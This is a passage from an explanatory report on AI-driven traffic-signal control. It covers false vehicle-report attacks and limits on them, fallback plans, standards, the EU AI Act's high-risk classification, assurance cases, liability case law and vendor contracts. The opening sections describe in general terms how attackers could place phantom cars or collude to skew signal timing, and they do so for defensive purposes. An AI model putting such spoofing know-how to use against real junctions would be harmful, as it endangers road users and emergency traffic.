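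Shen and colleagues tested the check only against the two I-SIG attacks already published. An attacker who knows about it could send reports that fit normal driving. Phantom cars would be hard to disprove if they were placed at the end of a real queue, out of the cameras' sight. The cameras and loops also have to be trustworthy. Ghena and colleagues cite a researcher who took control of a wireless detector buried in the road. In the system they studied, the cameras and controllers shared a network, so one break-in could have reached both.

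An ordinary actuated rule is a simpler safeguard. It ends a green when no car has crossed the stop-line loop for a few seconds, so a phantom queue on an empty side street gets only the minimum green. In the earlier example of a shadow on a detector, that stopped a busy main street for 17 seconds. Even if an attacker caused such a stop in every 70-second cycle, the average main-street driver would be delayed by less than 3 seconds. The rule is weaker where some real cars keep arriving on the side street, because each one extends the green.

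Minimum and maximum green times limit how far cars' reports can change the signal timing, but the range between them is too wide to prevent a jam. Capping how many cars each one can pose as helps less than one might expect. When Qu and colleagues let each colluder pose as at most three cars, the colluders still improved their score, which is based on their waiting time, by 65.7 percent over honest reporting.

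A limit on the combined effect of all unconfirmed reports is more promising, and a road agency can calculate it. The street used earlier to illustrate before-and-after studies has 30 seconds of green in a 70-second cycle, and its traffic arrives at 35 percent of the rate at which a queue clears. It therefore needs 0.35 × 70 = 24.5 seconds of green per cycle, which leaves 5.5 seconds spare.

| Green taken away by false reports | Effect on the street |
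|---|---|
| None | Average delay of 17.6 seconds |
| 4 seconds a cycle | Average delay of 21.3 seconds |
| 10 seconds a cycle | Queue grows by about 230 cars an hour, if one car a second can leave |

Limiting signal timing changes to 4 seconds reduces a potential jam to a minor delay, though an attacker could cause that delay all day. The limit has to apply to the total change from a trusted plan, since small changes in the same direction add up. It also applies when vehicle reports are true, so the agency loses some of the benefit of connected vehicles. Allowing larger changes when data from physical detectors supports them would recover part of that benefit.

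**Fallback to fixed plans.** A fixed-time plan ignores traffic reports, so falsified data cannot affect it. In the simulations described in the University of Minnesota's *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, false counts quickly degraded the learned controller but did not affect fixed timing.

A fixed plan can be unaffected by an attack and still perform worse than a learned controller that is under attack. At the Cologne junction, the average wait was 38.9 seconds with the fixed plan and 27.2 seconds with the learned controller under the stronger attack. Switching to the fixed plan would have lengthened the average wait, though drivers on the roads that the attack starved might have waited less. A newly timed fixed plan might also have brought the average wait below 38.9 seconds.

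Automatic fallback also helps attackers who want only to cause delay. They can send crude false reports that set off the alarm and leave the city with its worst timings. As with unusual demand, actuated control is the better first fallback as long as the junction's own detectors can be trusted.

Neither fallback helps against an intruder inside the controller, who can change the stored plans as easily as the live timing. After an intrusion, the agency would have to disconnect the junctions from one another, and technicians would have to compare the settings in each cabinet with a copy of the approved settings stored off the network.

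## Standards, approval and the legal meaning of "safety component"

A limit on how far a learned controller can change signal timings protects road users only if someone installs it and checks that it works. Road agencies have long checked signals in several ways, and a vendor who calls a product "approved" could mean that it passed any one of these checks.

Product certification covers a type of equipment. A laboratory tests a sample controller against a standard, and the result applies to every unit of that model. Installation approval covers one junction. An engineer signs off the timing plan, and technicians check on site that the lamps, detectors and forbidden pairs match the drawings. Assurance continues while the signals are in use, because traffic, software and the street all change.

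A certified controller at an approved junction can become unsafe while its certificate and signed approval remain in force, for instance if resurfacing encourages drivers to approach faster than the approved yellow time allows for. Learned control adds another source of change, since one software update can alter the timings at every junction overnight without anyone opening a controller cabinet.

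### What the equipment standards test

NEMA TS 2, from the National Electrical Manufacturers Association, is a widely used American standard for signal cabinets. Equipment has to work between −34 and 74 degrees Celsius and withstand vibration, voltage surges and short power cuts. The standard also lists functions that a controller must offer, such as minimum green times and pedestrian clearance, and faults that a conflict monitor must catch. A tester can put voltage on two conflicting green inputs and measure how long the monitor takes to trip.

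In Europe, EN 12675 sets functional-safety requirements for signal controllers, including the detection of conflicting greens and failed red lamps. EN 50556 covers the whole signal installation, from design to maintenance. The US *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* governs the appearance and meaning of each signal, the order of the colours and the timing of walk signals. It leaves the choice of phases and green times largely to engineering judgement.

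None of these documents includes a test for a learned timing policy. They cover only whether the equipment properly carries out a decision about who goes next. NEMA TS 2 defines a "hold" command, with which an outside computer can keep a green running. A policy could use it to leave a side street at red for ten minutes, with correct colours and full clearance times, and the equipment would still meet the standard. FHWA's sample requirements for adaptive systems come closer, because a city can test the whole system against them, but cities are not required to do so.

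### What the AI Act requires of a provider

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the learned system itself. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the body that supplies the system under its own name. For traffic signals, this is usually a vendor. The city that uses the system is the deployer.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some are products covered by existing EU safety laws, such as lifts and machinery, or safety components of those products. The Act's Annex I lists these laws. None was written for traffic signals, though a radio-linked detector may need a check under the radio equipment rules. Annex III lists other high-risk systems by use, including AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic.

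Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already in service is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, and this deadline will cover most traffic signals.

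The law firm Pinsent Masons lists the main subjects that the duties cover. The right-hand column below shows what each could mean for a controller that chooses signal phases.

| Subject | What the provider might show |
|---|---|
| Risk management | An analysis of long waits, queues near railways and snow, with a remedy for each |
| Data quality | Training traffic that includes pedestrians, school terms and holidays |
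| Documentation and records | The policy version, and a log of every phase request and every override |
| Information for the city | The road speeds, junction layouts and detectors for which the system is suitable |
| Human oversight | A way for operators to return the junction to its ordinary timings |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | Results with failed detectors and false vehicle counts, against a stated baseline |
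| Quality management and monitoring | A procedure for testing new versions and reviewing data from the street |

The provider also has to carry out a conformity assessment, demonstrating that the system meets these requirements, and then attach a CE marking. For the road traffic entry in Annex III, no outside body is involved, so the CE marking on a signal-timing product will rest on the vendor's own assessment. National authorities can inspect the product later, and the provider must report serious incidents.

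Agreed tests would make that self-assessment easier for vendors. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the others are still in development. For now, each vendor has to decide how many failed detectors a robust controller should tolerate.

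Retraining also raises the question of whether a system needs a new assessment. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The team on Interstate 24 made 16 releases by December 2024. A European provider could presumably do the same without repeating the assessment each time, if the first one described how it would retrain and test the policy. Letting the policy set clearance intervals for the first time would be much harder to present as routine.

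A city can also become a provider unintentionally. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that, under the Act, anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This could happen to a city that connects the output of an AI system meant to advise on signal timing directly to its signal controllers, with no engineer in between.

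### Is a signal-timing optimiser a safety component?

All of this depends on whether a system counts as a safety component, and a signal optimiser is a hard case because its purpose is to cut delay. Under the Act, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers them, whatever its purpose.

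The 2026 amendment added the explanation of purpose to the first alternative and kept the second. Recital 7 of the amending regulation states that a system intended solely for performance optimisation or service efficiency doesn't have a safety function. ERTICO, a European partnership of companies and public bodies for intelligent transport, describes such systems in *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* as explicitly excluded from the high-risk class. That overstates the change, since an optimiser can still qualify as a safety component under the second alternative.

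The European Commission's draft chapter on regulated products gives two examples of software that counts as a safety component. One is a program that makes a gas boiler burn more efficiently, if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. The other is a program that times lift doors, because a fault could injure somebody. By the same reasoning, a program that times traffic lights to save fuel would qualify if its faults could injure people.

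The rules for roads are less clear. Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's safety, but that the infrastructure can function without. A fire alarm in a data centre fits this description well, but a phase controller fits it poorly because it runs the junction rather than monitoring it, although the junction can fall back to other timings without it.

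In the draft chapter on Annex III, the European Commission accepts only systems that perform a safety function, such as detecting danger, preventing harm or limiting it. It excludes those that merely inform, support or optimise. An assessor should also consider whether a backup would prevent the harm. Its road examples include these:

- High-risk: a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly.
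- High-risk: an intelligent traffic control system that communicates with road users and can give some of them priority.
- High-risk: a system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges.
- Not high-risk: an analytics platform that suggests ways to improve traffic flow but does not directly trigger changes.
- Not high-risk: a tool that predicts when equipment needs maintenance, as one precaution among several.

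The general test and the examples are inconsistent. A system that adjusts the lights to the traffic is normally an optimiser, which the test excludes, yet the Commission lists it as high-risk. It justifies this partly by what a malfunction could cause, including gridlock, blocked ambulances and collisions between crossing streams. The consequences of malfunction are the second alternative in the definition, which the test leaves out. The Commission also excludes the analytics platform on the ground that traffic can function without it, but includes the heavy-object detector while noting that bridges can be managed without it. Whether a road can operate without a system therefore does little to determine the system's classification.

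Under the draft, a road system is high-risk only if the national government has identified the road authority or operator using it as critical under a 2022 directive on essential services. This condition could matter more than any of the above. A national motorway operator may well be listed and a small town may not, so the same controller could be high-risk on one side of a municipal boundary and not on the other. Vendors may not know which customers are listed. The Commission responds that a vendor can comply anyway, and that a listed city can require compliance in its contract without revealing its status.

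A court might reject that condition. In Annex III, the word "critical" comes before "digital infrastructure" but not before "road traffic", so a court could read the entry as covering every public road. But the entry's heading is "Critical infrastructure", which supports the Commission's reading. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

### Four systems under the draft

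The table assumes that the operator is on its government's list. The duties also apply only to systems that count as AI, and handwritten methods such as SCOOT and max pressure probably don't. A city could therefore avoid these duties by choosing a handwritten rule that can cause the same long queues.

| System | Is its purpose to reduce danger? | Could its failure endanger people? | Likely status |
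|---|---|---|---|
| Timing adviser | No | Only if an engineer accepts a bad change | Not high-risk |
| Direct phase controller | Usually not | Yes, through long waits and queues | High-risk |
| Pedestrian detector that adjusts crossing time | Yes | Yes, if it can end a crossing early | High-risk |
| Speed-limit controller | Yes | Yes, if it misses a queue | Probably high-risk |

A timing adviser such as Green Light closely resembles the excluded analytics platform because it is meant to smooth traffic and triggers nothing on the street. The engineer's review does not affect its classification, since the Commission states that human involvement does not change a system's purpose. Sales material also counts as evidence of purpose, so a vendor that advertised its adviser as a way to prevent crashes would weaken its case for exclusion.

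The best argument for a vendor of a direct phase controller is that the system only cuts delay and that the conflict monitor is a backup. This is a good answer to the danger of crossing greens, but not to a queue that reaches a railway or a pedestrian who gives up waiting, because the monitor registers no fault in either case. The argument would be stronger at a junction with a fixed maximum wait and a queue detector near the tracks, which would provide backups for those hazards too. Even so, the draft's example of a system that adjusts traffic lights describes this controller almost exactly, and a vendor who ignored it would be taking a considerable risk.

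Whether a pedestrian detector is a safety component depends on what the signal does with its output. A camera that adds crossing time for slow walkers qualifies because its purpose is to prevent injury, and the Commission counts missed detections as malfunctions. A camera that only counts pedestrians for a planning report does not. A camera that replaces the push button is harder to classify, since its purpose is convenience but a missed call can leave somebody waiting at the kerb until they cross on red. Selling the camera and the timing software as separate modules would do little to change the classification, because the Commission assesses components together when they jointly serve a listed use.

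**Speed-limit controller.** This is the clearest safety component of the four under the Act's wording, because warning drivers about a queue is a safety purpose. The draft makes this less certain because it requires a system to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and a lower limit protects drivers rather than the road. That narrower test is hard to defend because the Act's definition refers to people's health and safety.

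### The dispute over how much to cover

The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines. It published the draft on 19 May, and the consultation ended on 23 July, according to Arendt's *AI Act*, a law firm's timeline. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised final guidelines by the end of the year. They had not appeared by early December, so the classifications above could still change.

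Traffic Management 2.0, a platform within ERTICO, sent an open letter to the European AI Office asking it to consult the people who run traffic systems as it develops the guidelines. The request seems reasonable given the confusion over optimisers. The letter proposes discussing practical guidance, consistent classification by intended use, and a proportionate view of risk, particularly in distinguishing advisory tools from autonomous systems that can affect safety. The draft already makes that distinction in most of its road examples.

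Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too heavy and that the omnibus only postponed the problem. By contrast, the European consumer organisation BEUC criticised the omnibus changes for weakening key protections, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*.

The best argument for wide coverage of road systems is that nobody else checks the control policy. Equipment standards don't test it, and many crashes happen while every lamp shows a permitted colour. Self-assessment also costs less than an outside inspection. The argument is strong for phase controllers, including those in towns that no government has listed, but weaker for systems that only advise engineers. Boston reversed about a third of the changes it made on Green Light's advice, which it could do because each change was small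 and an engineer had a few weeks to measure its effect.

### Why failure-rate targets fit neural networks badly

Engineers in other industries already have a method for showing that a safety device is reliable enough. It comes from functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, such as a monitor that trips when it should. The basic standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, level 2 means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years), and level 3 means fewer than one per ten million hours.

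Failure-rate targets suit a relay, which wears out at a rate that engineers can measure on thousands of identical units. A neural network doesn't wear out, and a frozen policy normally makes the same choice when given the same input. A policy that mishandles 40-car queues will therefore do so whenever a stadium concert causes one. Its failure rate then depends on how often concerts are held, and doubles if the stadium holds twice as many.

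There may also be no agreed definition of a failure. A stuck relay has clearly failed, but nobody can tell whether a 50-second green was an error without knowing who was waiting.

Testing cannot fill the gap. By the rule used earlier for error-free trials, showing fewer than one failure per million hours takes three million hours without a failure, or 342 years at one junction, whereas the street trial by Li and colleagues lasted 9.16 hours. A city could collect the same hours by running 342 junctions for a year, but only if they all had the same policy and similar traffic. Each retraining would restart the count.

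IEC 61508 treats ordinary software differently from hardware because software doesn't wear out. Developers follow prescribed practices, such as tracing each requirement to the lines of code that meet it. Nobody can trace a requirement such as "do not strand pedestrians" to particular weights in a neural network.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, offers advice rather than requirements. It classifies AI partly by its relation to the safety function. A camera system that decides whether to extend a crossing is part of that function. A learned phase controller is outside it but can change how often the protective equipment has to act. A forecasting tool with no connection to the signals does not affect the safety function. The usual solution is to apply the failure-rate target to a simple conventional guard that limits what the learned component can do.

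Even then, the network can affect how often conflicting greens go undetected. Suppose faults in the cabinet produce conflicting greens once in ten years at each junction, and the monitor misses one fault in a thousand. A city with 1,000 junctions would have an undetected conflict about once in ten years. If the faults come from switching the lamps, and a learned policy raises the number of yellows from 51 to 120 an hour, the interval falls to a little over four years, although the monitor is as reliable as before.

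### An assurance case for one junction

An assurance case is a written argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. It can combine a failure rate for the monitor with other kinds of evidence for the policy. If a learned phase controller replaced the actuated control at the junction described at the start, with its 30-mile-per-hour main street and 60-foot crossing, the main claim would be that people suffer no more injuries than before in the traffic and weather the agency has listed. That claim would rest on narrower ones.

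| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflicting greens last longer than about half a second | The controller refuses forbidden pairs, and the monitor trips if one appears | A bench test of all 20 forbidden pairs, and a formal check of the guard | The same mistake in both tables |
| Everyone has time to clear the junction | Engineers set the limits, and the learned system cannot change them | Measured approach speeds, and a daily comparison with the approved settings | Speeds that rise after approval |
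| Nobody waits more than 120 seconds to cross | A fixed timer brings up the crossing even if every detector fails | Signal logs, and a test with the push button disconnected | Trains and ambulances that interrupt the timer |
| Crashes do not increase | A guard stops the policy from changing the lights more often than before, and waits stay short | Hard braking and red-light running, with the old and new controllers on alternate days | No reliable way to convert these counts into crashes |

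The last claim is the weakest, and it matters most to the people using the junction. With six crashes a year, the formula used earlier gives about 72 years of data before installation and another 72 after it to detect a 20 percent rise. Even detecting a doubling would take about four years of data on each side. More bench tests of the monitor would strengthen the first claim but not this one.

An agency can deal with that weakness by pooling crash records with other cities that use the same policy, or by confining the controller to hours when staff are watching. It can also agree in advance on a result that would make it switch back, such as a 10 percent rise in red-light running over a month. It should state in the case that the crash claim rests on indirect evidence, so that whoever approves the installation knows which risk they are accepting.

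The case also needs conditions under which it stops applying. The clearance times assume dry-road braking, so when there is snow on the road, the junction should return to actuated control, with a longer yellow if drivers don't slow down. The agency has to review the third and fourth claims again when the policy version changes, and the second when the speed limit changes. It can reuse the argument at the next junction but will have to collect most of the evidence again, because the crossing may be wider or the drivers faster.

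## Who answers when a learned system fails

An engineer who approves a junction accepts a known risk on behalf of the people who use it. If one of them gets hurt, the approval helps show who decided what, but it doesn't settle who has to explain the failure, correct it or pay for it.

Responsibility means having a task to do, such as testing the conflict monitor or retraining the model. Accountability means having to explain what happened and put it right. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. A city can delegate signal timing to a vendor and still have to explain a week of bad timing to its residents. A court can decide that the city owes an injured person nothing, even if the city's engineers chose the timing badly.

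### Five parties at one junction

Even a small project can involve many organisations. Sustainable Silicon Valley's *iTSP Final Report* (2022) describes a pilot in East Palo Alto, California, that gave buses priority at signals. An association of local governments paid for it, Sustainable Silicon Valley managed it, a company called LYT supplied the technology, and the city and the bus operator were partners. The table shows the usual division of duties, which contracts and local law can change.

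| Party | Responsible for | Accountable to | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| City or road agency | The objective, the fixed limits, repairs and the fallback | Residents, the council and, in the EU, the national authority | The city, unless the law gives it immunity |
| Vendor | Training, testing and updating the model | The city and, in the EU, the national authority | The vendor, under its contract, for negligence or for a defective product |
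| Signing engineer | Clearance times and limits at the junction | The employer and the licensing board | Usually the employer |
| Control-room operator | Responding to alarms and overriding the system | A supervisor | Usually the employer |
| Funding agency | Conditions attached to the money | Its own government and auditors | Seldom the agency, because it doesn't run the signals |

Operators can fairly be held responsible only for failures they had the time, information and authority to stop. A learned controller that chooses a phase every 5 seconds at 50 junctions makes 36,000 choices an hour, more than anyone could review. An operator can be responsible for ignoring an alarm, but the city is responsible if the system lacked an alarm it needed.

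### When American cities are immune

In the United States, state laws shield public bodies from many lawsuits. This immunity typically covers discretionary decisions, in which officials weigh competing public aims, because legislators don't want courts to remake policy. It often doesn't cover a failure to repair a known fault.

Most states whose courts have considered signal timing treat it as discretionary. Iowa is an exception, and its reasoning is useful for learned systems. In *Graber v. City of Ankeny* (Iowa Supreme Court, 2003), Judith Graber entered a junction on green, and a driver who had a red light hit her car. The driver testified that the signal had changed too quickly to allow a stop, and Graber sued the city over the timing.

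The court first asked whether the city had exercised any judgement. Graber argued that it had not, because an engineer had simply fed data into a computer. The court disagreed, since using computed figures does not remove judgement and nothing suggested that the city had relied on them alone. The court then asked whether immunity protects that kind of judgement. It found that it did not, because the city's reasons all concerned general safety and nobody had balanced economic, social or political aims. Graber could therefore sue, but she still had to prove negligence, and a jury in an earlier trial had sided with the city.

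Elsewhere she would probably have lost on the second question. The Minnesota Court of Appeals had held in 1984 that the city of Robbinsdale was immune from a claim that its signals gave pedestrians too little time to cross. In a later case, the court also gave weight to the lack of evidence that a city knew of a danger.

Colorado separates bad timing from broken signals more sharply. A city there loses immunity if it fails to repair a signal that shows "conflicting directions" and so creates a danger that it knew or should have known about. In *Sandoval v. City of Colorado Springs* (2026), Bernard Sandoval stopped at a signal that had gone dark, assumed that the junction was a four-way stop, and drove on. The cross street still had a green light, and a car on it hit him. A lower court found no conflict, because drivers must treat a dark signal as a stop sign and give way. The Colorado Supreme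 Court reversed in May, reasoning that a driver at the dark signal cannot tell whether the cross traffic has working lights and that no traffic law covers that situation.

In *Lyons v. City of Aurora* (1999), described in the same judgment, a car struck a pedestrian whose signal had not given her enough time to cross six lanes. Aurora kept its immunity because its signals never showed conflicting directions at the same time.

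Under these rules, a Colorado city is open to lawsuits mainly over conflicting signals, which the conflict monitor is there to prevent. The city is probably immune from suits over long waits and spreading queues, the hazards a learned policy is more likely to add, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to check for them.

States also draw the line between signal timing and repair differently. In *Johnson v. Vermont Agency of Transportation*, the Vermont Superior Court granted the state immunity even for routine maintenance of a signal.

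### An update that nobody at the city approved

Suppose a vendor retrains its model on Sunday night, the new version makes people on a side street wait much longer, and a car hits a pedestrian on Wednesday. None of these courts had to consider software that changes without a decision by the city, so any answer about who is liable involves some guesswork.

The original decision to buy a learned system is probably discretionary. *Kohl v. City of Phoenix* (2007), the law firm Osborn Maledon's summary of an Arizona case, reports that the city was not liable for leaving a junction without a signal. Phoenix had used a computer model to rank junctions, and the trial court had found the city immune for its decision to use that model.

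The update itself is harder to classify. The city made no choice on Sunday night, so it would struggle to pass Iowa's first test. In Tennessee, the city could instead be protected. *Davis Ex Rel. Davis v. City of Cleveland* (1986) reasoned that a signal running as programmed is not defective, so a claim about its yellow-light timing depends on the employees who set it. After an automatic update, no employee has set the timing, so an injured person could have no claim against the city. The vendor would then be the obvious party to sue, because immunity laws mainly protect public bodies, although some states also protect contractors.

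If residents complained on Monday and the city left the new version running, the case would look more like a failure to repair a known fault. That is the best argument against the city, except in states such as Colorado, where a long wait doesn't count as a conflicting signal.

A city that approves each version before use takes on a duty to check it, and may be blamed if it checks carelessly. But it can also show what it decided and why. Under Iowa's test, that record helps the city when the decision involves competing aims, such as how much a full bus should count against a queue of cars. Ankeny lost even though it had considered whether to favour some drivers over others, so a city should write down the aims it balanced when it makes the decision.

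### What EU law adds

National law, not EU law, determines whether a city has immunity. EU law adds duties to prevent and report failures and allows claims against the manufacturer.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what the AI Act requires of a deployer such as a city. The city must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the city has reason to think the system endangers people, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national authority. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, though it may control none if they are stored in a vendor's cloud.

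*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, points out that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. It asks for a named reviewer, the decisions that person can make, the trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happened.

Like the provider's duties, these now start in December 2027. Article 73 separately requires the provider to report serious incidents. It covers any incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a phrase the European Commission (2025) quotes from the Act. The normal deadline is 15 days, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*. It is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of that kind, according to the law firm Freshfields. A deployer that identifies a serious incident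 must tell the provider first, and immediately.

The word "irreversible" probably excludes most traffic jams. If a learned controller blocked a city centre for five hours, but the roads cleared by evening and nobody was seriously harmed, the national authority might never receive a report. Some vendors may have to report even less. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, vendors already covered by equivalent EU reporting rules, such as those on network security, would have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the draft.

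Signal vendors don't have to report anything under Article 73 until December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, doesn't postpone Article 73, but it does postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, and the reporting duty depends on those rules. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same date.

The European Commission's *Article 27* requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they deploy it, but exempts critical infrastructure, including road traffic. The assessment lists the groups affected, the risks to each, the human oversight and the way to complain. The exemption has some logic because a signal doesn't make decisions about named individuals as a benefits system does. However, it also removes the only point at which EU law would have required a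 city to record who waits longer under a new controller, though a city can still choose to do the assessment.

The EU's Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) gives injured people a more direct route to compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* attributes that date to a recent correction. Inside Privacy explains that manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product whether or not they were careless. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

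The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) treats a substantial modification as placing the product on the market anew, even if it results from an AI system's continuous learning. A controller installed in 2025 could therefore come under the directive after a major retraining in 2027. A routine weekly update probably wouldn't be substantial, but the original manufacturer can still be liable for a defect that its own update introduces.

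The directive lets individuals claim compensation for injury and for damage to property or data, but not for time lost in a traffic jam. It leaves claims against a careless city to national law. Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law, and Baird (2026) counted only three that had finished by September.

### Four failures and how to prove them

When a stuck relay gives two crossing streets a green light and two cars collide, the claimant has to show that both greens were lit and for how long, and that the city knew or should have known about the fault. The monitor's fault log and the controller's event log give the duration if their clocks agree. Repair tickets and phone records show what the city knew.

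If the monitor tripped after half a second, the city had no time to learn of the fault, so the claim would have to rest on an earlier mistake, such as a missed test or a wrong table of permitted pairs. If the signal showed conflicting greens for three hours after two residents had called, Colorado's exception would fit closely. The learned model is probably irrelevant, and the vendor can show this if its logs record every request.

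Suppose a pedestrian at the junction described at the start presses the button while the main street is green. An actuated signal with a 60-second maximum would show the walk signal after about 65 seconds. The learned controller takes 300 seconds, and the pedestrian gives up after 200, crosses on red and is struck. The claimant has to prove that the wait was abnormal, that the model caused it and that it led the pedestrian to cross.

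To find out whether a learned signal controller failed a pedestrian, an engineer needs the time of the button press, the phase log, the detector readings and the exact version of the model. The engineer can then replay the readings through that version and through the old rules. If the log shows no button press, that proves little, because the person may not have pressed the button or it may have been broken.

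Even with good records, the claim against the city would probably fail in Colorado or Minnesota. The California Supreme Court has said that pedestrians have a right to rely on traffic signals, but this pedestrian crossed against one. In the EU, the vendor could face a claim that a controller without a maximum wait is defective, and the pedestrian's own conduct could reduce any compensation.

The hardest case to prove is an ambulance held in a jam that the model created. Suppose a trip that normally takes 8 minutes takes 14, and the patient dies. A replay of that hour with the previous signal timings gives 12 minutes, so the model accounts for 2 of the 6 extra minutes and heavy traffic for the other 4. The family would then have to show, with medical evidence, that those 2 minutes changed the outcome.

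The relevant records are the ambulance's position trace, the dispatch times, the queue counts, the phase log and any request for a priority green. A replay of the events is only an estimate, but the city can act on weaker evidence than a court needs. If the replay suggests that the model doubled the queue on a hospital route, the city should explain this and switch the model off there, whether or not anyone can prove that it caused a death.

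When an attacker causes a jam with false vehicle data, the attacker is at fault, but investigators may never identify them. The claim then depends on whether the city or vendor should have prevented the jam. The claimant first has to show that the data was false, which requires the raw vehicle messages and an independent count. If the messages report 40 cars in a lane but only 3 cross the stop-line detector during a 30-second green, most of the 40 probably didn't exist, although a stalled car or a faulty detector could produce the same count.

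The claimant then has to show that a reasonable precaution was missing, such as a limit on how far unconfirmed reports can shift the timings. Under the new EU directive, a third party's part in the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective product. But most people in the jam would have lost only time, so perhaps nobody would have a claim worth bringing. Accountability matters most here because a public explanation may be the only remedy drivers get.

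### What cities put in registers and contracts

San José, California, publishes reviews of the algorithms it uses. Its *AI System review* covers LYT.transit, software that estimates when a bus will reach each signal and requests a green light for that time. The review is more specific than most public documents on signal software. It names the vendor and the type of model, lists the inputs, and gives conditions in which the model performs badly, such as drifting GPS positions or poor mobile coverage. It also discloses that LYT retrains the model weekly on data from the street.

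The review is weaker on harm. It lists longer travel times and congestion as the main consequences of poor performance and does not mention pedestrians, although extra green time for a bus is taken from other road users. When asked whether the vendor or an independent party had published a validation report, LYT, the vendor, cited its own. It answered a question about how the city could flag problems by describing a web portal that shows results. The review approved the system partly because a 2019 pilot suggested that it might cut travel times by more than 15 percent. San José has since extended the system from two bus routes to all 24, according to Route Fifty's *California city taps AI to improve public bus service and increase ridership* (2026).

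The system also shows why contracts matter. *Cloud-Based Intelligent Transit Signal Priority* (Kobayashi and Menard, 2020) presents the lack of new hardware at the signals as an advantage. According to the City of San José's questionnaire, the requests come from LYT's cloud, so the vendor initially holds the records an investigator would want. The table lists contract terms that would secure the evidence needed in the four cases.

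| Subject | What the contract should say |
|---|---|
| Logs | The city receives its own copy of every input, request and override, with synchronised clocks |
| Updates | The vendor gives notice, tests each version on recorded traffic, waits for approval and can restore the previous version |
| Old versions | The vendor keeps every version that has run on the street and replays it on request |
| Incidents | The vendor stops retraining after a serious crash until investigators have copied the system |
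| Audit | An engineer chosen by the city can test the system and publish the results |
| Exit | The city owns working timing plans for every junction and can switch to them without the vendor |

The incident term supports the AI Act's requirement that a provider inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. Weekly retraining would automatically make such a change if the vendor kept only the latest version.

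Six months of logs is not enough, because under the new directive an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable. Keeping decision logs for three years takes little storage. If a controller makes a decision every 5 seconds and each record takes a kilobyte, the logs fill about 19 gigabytes per junction, or 19 terabytes for 1,000 junctions. Camera footage would take far more space and raises privacy problems, so a city could keep only the footage from around the time of a crash.

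Cities can negotiate such terms together. Pavilion's *Centralized Transit Signal Priority Solution* lists San José's contract with LYT as renewable until 9 August 2027 and as containing cooperative language, which normally lets other agencies buy on the same terms. Agencies that do so can inherit both the contract's good clauses and its omissions.

The exit term works only if the city still has people who can time signals. San José's staff judged that placing bus-priority requests by hand would be unfeasible, but the city can stop giving priority and the signals will keep their ordinary timings. A controller that chooses every phase, however, needs a fallback plan, and someone has to keep its timings current. If an engineer needs two days to measure and retime a junction, a city that retimes each of its 300 signals every three years needs about 200 working days a year, or roughly one full-time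 engineer.
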